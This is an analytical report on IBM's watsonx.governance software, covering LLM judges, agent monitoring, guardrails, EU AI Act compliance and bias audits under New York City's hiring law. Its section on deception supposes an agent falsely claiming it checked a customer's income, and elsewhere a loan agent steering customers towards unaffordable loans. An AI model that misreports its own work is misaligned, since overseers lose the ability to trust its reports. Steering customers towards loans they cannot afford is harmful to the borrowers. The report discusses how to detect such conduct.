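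Based on these figures, the judge would raise many false alarms for a chatbot that is usually right. About 35% of the answers in the data set were unfaithful, so the judge must have wrongly flagged roughly 29% of the faithful ones. Suppose the loan chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are unfaithful. A judge with the same error rates would catch 41 of them and also flag about 280 faithful answers. Staff would have to read about 320 answers to find those 41, and would still miss nine. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because Chen and colleagues picked questions on which a model had probably gone wrong.

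They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, as the judge, and newer models do better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges using about 541,000 judgments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.70. On a set of questions with objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached a kappa of 0.88. GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 0.31, almost the same as the much smaller Qwen 3 8B at 0.29.

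On a test of human preferences, where there is no correct answer, even the best judge scored only 0.51, although it had picked the same answer as the human raters 85% of the time. Part of that difference is probably due to ties, which the 85% figure excludes. A judge that a supplier advertises as having "85% agreement" may therefore still be mediocre.

The choice of judge therefore matters, and IBM leaves it to the customer. The example in IBM's programming manual uses Granite 3.3 8B, one of the company's own small models. Norman and colleagues didn't test this model, but their results for other small models give a bank good reason to test it before relying on it. IBM also scheduled the model to be withdrawn from its shared cloud service in February 2026. A chatbot's scores may change sharply when a bank switches judges, even if the chatbot is the same, so the bank should first grade a batch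 of old answers with both judges.

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, which made the test hard, and choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring one. Still, a bank shouldn't reject a chatbot because of one verdict near the limit.

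Precise instructions seem to help LLM judges. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to cyberattacks, gave LLM judges a detailed marking scheme and compared their scores with a security expert's. Agreement was 0.94 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Only one expert did the marking, but the method is easy to copy. A bank could ask its loan specialists to write the marking scheme and grade a few hundred answers before using an LLM judge for the rest.

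*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had several models judge the same answers against source documents, and found no robust evidence that judges generally miss errors in answers from their own model. Using Granite both to write answers and to grade them, as a bank might, therefore looks less risky than commonly feared.

### Monitoring agents

An agent can fail at any of several steps, and a score for its final answer doesn't show which step failed. IBM (2025) offered a preview of metrics for agents in the first week of March. On 18 June, IBM (2025) announced that developers could build evaluation steps into an agent.

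A developer adds a line of code above each step that needs a score. For a loan agent, she might measure context relevance where the agent retrieves documents and faithfulness where it writes the answer. If the first score is low and the second is high, the agent is accurately repeating irrelevant documents, and she should fix the search before changing the model.

Other metrics cover the agent's use of tools. "Tool call syntactic accuracy" measures whether the agent writes a request in the correct form, but a correctly formed request to change a customer's repayment date can still name the wrong customer. IBM's sample applications also measure whether the agent chose the correct tool and gave it appropriate details, which is closer to what a bank needs to know.

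Since 12 December 2025, customers have been able to monitor agents built in watsonx Orchestrate while the agents are in use. The software collects a trace (a record of each step the agent took), calculates metrics from it and shows alerts in watsonx.governance. IBM's *Now GA* lists success rates, response times and token use, which determines much of the cost. Staff can open a single conversation to see where it went wrong or look across many to find where users gave up.

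These metrics mostly measure whether an agent works and what it costs. A loan agent could complete every task quickly and cheaply while steering customers towards loans they can't afford. To detect that, the bank would have to define its own measure of suitable advice, which the software allows.

Monitoring detects problems only after they happen. If an hourly test finds that an agent revealed someone's address, a customer has probably already seen it. To catch problems sooner, IBM provides guardrails that filter text as it passes through the system. By December 2025 they could check for personal information, off-topic requests, unsupported answers and invented tool calls. Guardrails can also raise false alarms, which are more disruptive than those on a monitoring dashboard because they can block a customer's legitimate question instead of just wasting a reviewer's time.

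### Deception and dangerous capabilities

The newer edition of IBM's *Evaluation metrics* covers accuracy, fairness, drift, text quality, retrieval, toxic language, personal data, speed and explanations. The tools for agents add checks for violence, "unethical behavior", evasiveness and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions). IBM's "red-teaming" metrics measure how well a system withstands hostile prompts and whether it reveals its hidden instructions. None of the metrics IBM lists tests whether a model deceives people or has dangerous capabilities.

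The listed metrics that sound close to a test for deception measure only the text. To detect deception, a tester needs to compare a model's statements with what it did or had reason to believe. For example, an agent may claim in a polite, relevant and harmless sentence that it checked a customer's income when it didn't. Someone could find the lie by comparing the sentence with the trace, but none of the listed metrics is designed to do this.

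Testing for dangerous capabilities means setting a model difficult tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and seeing how far it gets. IBM's harm checks can flag dangerous answers in a bank's traffic, but customers asking about loans will rarely prompt any. A bank that wants to know what its model could do for other users, or with more powerful tools, has to rely on the model's developer or an outside tester.

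## How IBM turns regulation into a product and sells it

The owner of the loan chatbot also needs to know which laws apply to it. watsonx.governance provides a questionnaire for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and IBM's *Completing an applicability assessment* explains how to complete it. The person assigned to the task opens the questionnaire from the use case and answers the questions, adding comments or files to some of them. The software then determines whether the Act applies and which of four risk categories the project belongs to: prohibited, high, limited or minimal. The stakeholders then review the use case and can check the history of each answer to see whether someone has changed it, for example from "yes" to "no".

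The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses but attaches duties to them, including record keeping and human oversight. "Limited risk" usually means a system such as a chatbot, where people must know they are dealing with AI, and "minimal" covers the rest. But IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* says that the Act doesn't define "limited risk" as a category, and that systems described as minimal risk may still have transparency duties. A single label can therefore leave out some of a system's duties. For example, a high-risk system that talks to customers has to meet both the high-risk rules and the transparency rules.

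The person filling in the questionnaire also has to answer the hardest question, which is whether the system is high-risk under the Act. AI that evaluates whether someone is creditworthy is high-risk. A chatbot that only explains loan terms probably isn't. If the chatbot asks for a customer's income and tells her how much she could borrow, a lawyer has to decide whether it is evaluating her creditworthiness. Rangarao and colleagues note that the bank's duties also depend on whether the law regards the bank as the system's "provider" or only its "deployer".

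In June 2025 IBM extended this approach to other rules with Compliance Accelerators, a paid add-on that loads selected laws, standards and frameworks into the software. Users find the duties that apply to them and map those duties to their own projects. The texts IBM named differ considerably in legal force, and customers still have decisions to make about each one.

| Text | What it is | A question the customer still has to answer |
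|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Does the chatbot evaluate creditworthiness? |
| SR 11-7 | Guidance for US banks, replaced in April 2026 | Which models matter enough for close oversight? |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Binding city law on AI in hiring and promotion | Does the software's score outweigh every other factor? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary international standard for managing AI | Which parts of the company should it cover? |
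| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US framework | How much risk will the company accept? |

With all five in one place, the compliance team would need to file a test of the loan chatbot only once, and it might serve as evidence under several of them. But someone still has to judge whether the test is good enough for each.

### Laws that changed after June 2025

Two of the five texts have changed substantially since IBM announced the add-on. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the EU diplomatic service's website, but governments approved a delay five weeks before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

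Other parts of the Act took effect on schedule. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and most of the transparency rules since August 2026, when enforcement of both began. So a European bank has another year to prepare its credit-scoring model, but it already has to make sure customers know its loan chatbot is a machine.

In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, European Union lawmakers partly blamed the late preparation of technical standards. A company that follows these standards can presume that its system conforms to the Act. Without them, compliance software can show a bank that it has a duty to make its model "accurate" or "robust", but the bank has no agreed test for whether it has done enough.

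The same regulation also softened a duty that applies to almost every company using AI. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support it. A company that copied the old wording into its internal policies could still be holding itself to the stricter rule.

The change to SR 11-7 goes further, because the Federal Reserve has replaced the document. The Federal Reserve says the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. Banks still have good reason to manage their models, but suppliers can no longer sell them software by warning that they will be criticised for departing from the guidance. Customers who bought the SR 11-7 content should also check that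 they have the new text.

These changes help IBM's case in one respect, because a bank that has linked its projects to individual duties can search for those affected by a new deadline instead of rereading assessments kept in separate documents. But the links are current only if the text they point to is. In June 2026, IBM listed "AI horizon scanning", which would monitor regulation, as a future feature.

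### From fines to agents

IBM overstated what watsonx.governance does when it announced the software in November 2023. It offered "a 'nutrition label' for AI" and said the software could "translate regulations into enforceable policies".

Unlike nutrition labels, which food companies print for the people who eat the food, IBM's factsheets stay mostly inside the company that uses the AI. A borrower refused by a bank's model, for example, would not normally see one. According to IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance*, users can download the factsheets or send them to stakeholders and auditors.

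"Enforceable policies" is true in a narrow sense. The bank's lawyers must decide what a law requires before staff can turn that decision into a compulsory form, an approval or a limit that triggers an alert. Nineteen months later, IBM described the Compliance Accelerators more modestly and more accurately, saying that users "identify relevant obligations" and map them.

In IBM's *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, written in early 2024, product director Heather Gentile presents watsonx.governance as a way to get ready for the law. In a legal notice at the end of the article, IBM states that it gives no legal advice and doesn't warrant that its products will make a client compliant. Software companies commonly add such notices, and IBM could hardly guarantee the behaviour of a system it doesn't control, but buyers should still read the notice alongside the slogan.

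Gentile's article also oversimplifies the Act's rules on emotion recognition. She lists it among the prohibited systems, then mentions rules on notifying customers when a company uses it. The Act bans emotion recognition mainly in workplaces and schools and regulates it elsewhere.

The early pitch relied heavily on the cost of breaking the law. Gentile quoted fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a year later Rangarao and colleagues gave the Act's maximum, €35 million or 7%. They also put more emphasis on a second argument, that governance lets a company adopt AI faster. They compared it to the brakes on a car, which make people willing to drive fast. A company can quickly approve its many low-risk projects if it can reliably identify the dangerous ones.

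Yusuf had already made part of this argument in the 2023 announcement, saying that companies were held back by their inability to govern models. The argument is plausible, but the handbook doesn't compare how long projects took before and after a company installed the software. For the wider benefits of governance, such as attracting staff, Rangarao and colleagues cite work from the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which is not independent of IBM.

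Since 2025 IBM has increasingly sold software for controlling AI agents. In June 2025 it promised to bring AI security and governance together and to support compliance checks against 12 frameworks through Guardium AI Security. By November 2026, Livingston and Ashoori (2026) were arguing in *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* that a company has to show that an agent achieved the intended business result and stayed within its authority. This sales argument doesn't depend on a legal deadline, because a bank whose agent can change repayment dates has reason to supervise it whatever the EU decides.

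IBM also plans to use agents for governance itself, and its June 2026 roadmap includes "use case onboarding agents" to help automate risk and compliance work. These could save the loans manager from typing the same details into several forms, but they could also make it easier for her to approve answers she hasn't thought about. The software uses those answers to assign risks and legal duties.

### Consultants, rival models and rankings

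For a fee, IBM's consultants will help with much of the judgement that the software leaves to the customer. In 2023 IBM offered help with setting up ethics boards, training staff and managing regulatory risk. In 2025 it added services for finding a company's AI systems and securing them. The consulting may well be worth having, since software alone can't give a bank an ethics board. But a buyer comparing prices should budget for the consultants as well as the licence, and for the Compliance Accelerators if it wants the preloaded texts.

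Supporting rivals' models, including OpenAI's, lets IBM sell oversight to companies that never buy an IBM model. It suits customers too, since few large companies would want a separate inventory for each supplier. IBM also has a version for American government agencies on Amazon's government cloud.

For outside endorsement, IBM points to Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology. On 17 June 2026 Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms. The chart sorts suppliers into four groups by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", and Gartner named IBM a "Leader", the best of the four. Ashoori and Byrd (2026) announced the result the same day in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*. Ashoori runs product and engineering for watsonx.governance, and Byrd works in marketing.

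The ranking is some evidence that IBM is a serious supplier with a broad product, but it doesn't measure whether customers' AI systems became fairer or made fewer mistakes. In the notice accompanying the announcement, Gartner says that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact, and that it does not advise buyers to choose only the highest-rated suppliers.

In November 2026 IBM announced that it was also a Leader in Gartner's first ranking of platforms for managing agents, which covered 13 suppliers. According to Livingston and Ashoori, Gartner identified three strengths: measuring business outcomes, meeting regulatory needs in different countries, and combining governance with the running of agents. Gartner's reports normally also list cautions about each supplier, so a buyer has reason to ask for the full report.

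### The customers and IBM's own use

Rangarao and colleagues devote a chapter of their handbook to three customers. They name none of them, and all three projects were pilots.

The first example is a pilot at a French cooperative bank, which connected OpenPages to Légifrance, the French government's database of legislation. The bank's lawyers had been tracking changes in the law with Excel. An earlier trial had already imported consumer law and Europe's data protection rules. This is a sensible use of GRC software, and it supports IBM's claim that the product can bring in legal texts. The example appears under the heading of credit risk, with talk of fair loan approvals and alerts about biased decisions, but the description includes no test of a credit model, so it can't show that the software makes lending fairer.

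The British bank's chatbot, mentioned earlier, is the closest match to the loan chatbot. The pilot produced a dashboard and measured faithfulness, answer relevance, and how the chatbot handled failed requests and spelling mistakes. Rangarao and colleagues give no scores, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot was good to begin with or improved. Nobody seems to have checked the case study very closely, since it expands "HAP" as "highly autonomous processes", when the term stands for hate, abuse and profanity in IBM's own metrics.

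The third customer is a Belgian drug company. IBM develops and manages more than 150 websites for it, and developers were struggling to find and reuse parts of them. The pilot used watsonx.ai to write technical documentation and watsonx.governance to "centralize and streamline governance" of the websites' components. The reported results are better documentation and more productive developers, with no figures for either. Even with figures, these results would provide little evidence about controlling the risks of AI.

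The handbook's legal notices describe its client examples as "for illustrative purposes only", which is fair, since they show what people have tried to do with the product. IBM has also named the British lender Nationwide Building Society and the telecoms group e& among its consulting clients for AI strategy and governance, but the announcement doesn't establish that either uses watsonx.governance.

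Rangarao and colleagues report that IBM itself creates "100s of new and governed AI use cases per quarter". The count is IBM's own, and the company gives no earlier figure for comparison. Even 200 a quarter would be about three every working day, which suggests that a large company can keep such a process moving. The figure doesn't show how many projects reviewers rejected or changed, or how many caused trouble later, and a company could reach the same total by approving everything.

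### Paperwork without safer systems

The strongest criticism of governance software is that a company can buy it, fill in every form and still have AI that is no safer. New York City's experience with Local Law 144 lends this criticism some support. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

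The main measure, the "impact ratio", is calculated like IBM's disparate impact, by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can comply with it after publishing a ratio of 0.5, though other discrimination laws still apply.

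For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not call the other employers non-compliant, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

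Employers also have a reason to describe it in a way that suits them. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a published audit showing bias could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

Compliance software could fit into this. A recruitment manager might answer "no" when a questionnaire asks whether the score outweighs every other factor. The software records that the law doesn't apply, the stakeholders approve, and the company has a complete file explaining why it never tested the tool for bias. If recruiters in practice interview only the people with the highest scores, the file is wrong, though nothing in it would show the error.

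Companies that carry out audits can still learn too little from them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits its researchers could find up to November 2024. It found missing demographic data, results pooled in ways that were hard to interpret, questionable use of test data, and metrics that didn't match how employers used the tools. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group.

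Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose that in the example above another 50 people applied without giving their sex, and the software rejected them all. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate falls to 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.53. This is the worst case, but readers can't tell from the published figure that it is possible. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that the ratios for many of the tools could fall below 0.8.

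Automating the audit doesn't remove these problems. The audit firm Eticas built a tool to streamline compliance with the law, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reported difficulties with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. An employer could use IBM's software to calculate the ratio, but the law still requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company.

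The city hasn't pressed employers very hard either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. The law firm warns that employers may face stricter enforcement as a result. Unless that happens, employers with sparse compliance records face little risk of a penalty.

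These studies examined a law and the audits it produced, and none tested watsonx.governance. The comparison is also unfair to IBM in one way, because the audits are annual, while a company can set IBM's software to test a model every hour and alert the people who can fix it. In both cases, though, the organisation under scrutiny decides what is covered and supplies the information.

In IBM's answer to the critics, Rangarao and colleagues concede that governance doesn't scale when people do it by hand. One language model may now serve dozens of projects in departments that rarely talk to each other. If its supplier changes the licence, someone has to find every project that uses it, which is much easier with a shared inventory than with spreadsheets and emails.

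Gerchick and colleagues unintentionally provide some of the best support for this argument. They spent hundreds of hours finding audits on employers' websites and copying figures out of incompatible formats. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers recommend storing audits centrally, using standard formats and keeping old records, which is close to what IBM sells for use inside a company.

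The critics and IBM are therefore partly talking about different costs. Software makes it cheaper to store, find and update records, and a company with hundreds of AI projects probably can't supervise them without it. It does much less to reduce the cost of having a knowledgeable person question what a project's owner has written. If a bank doubles the number of projects it registers but keeps the same three reviewers, each project gets half as much of their attention.
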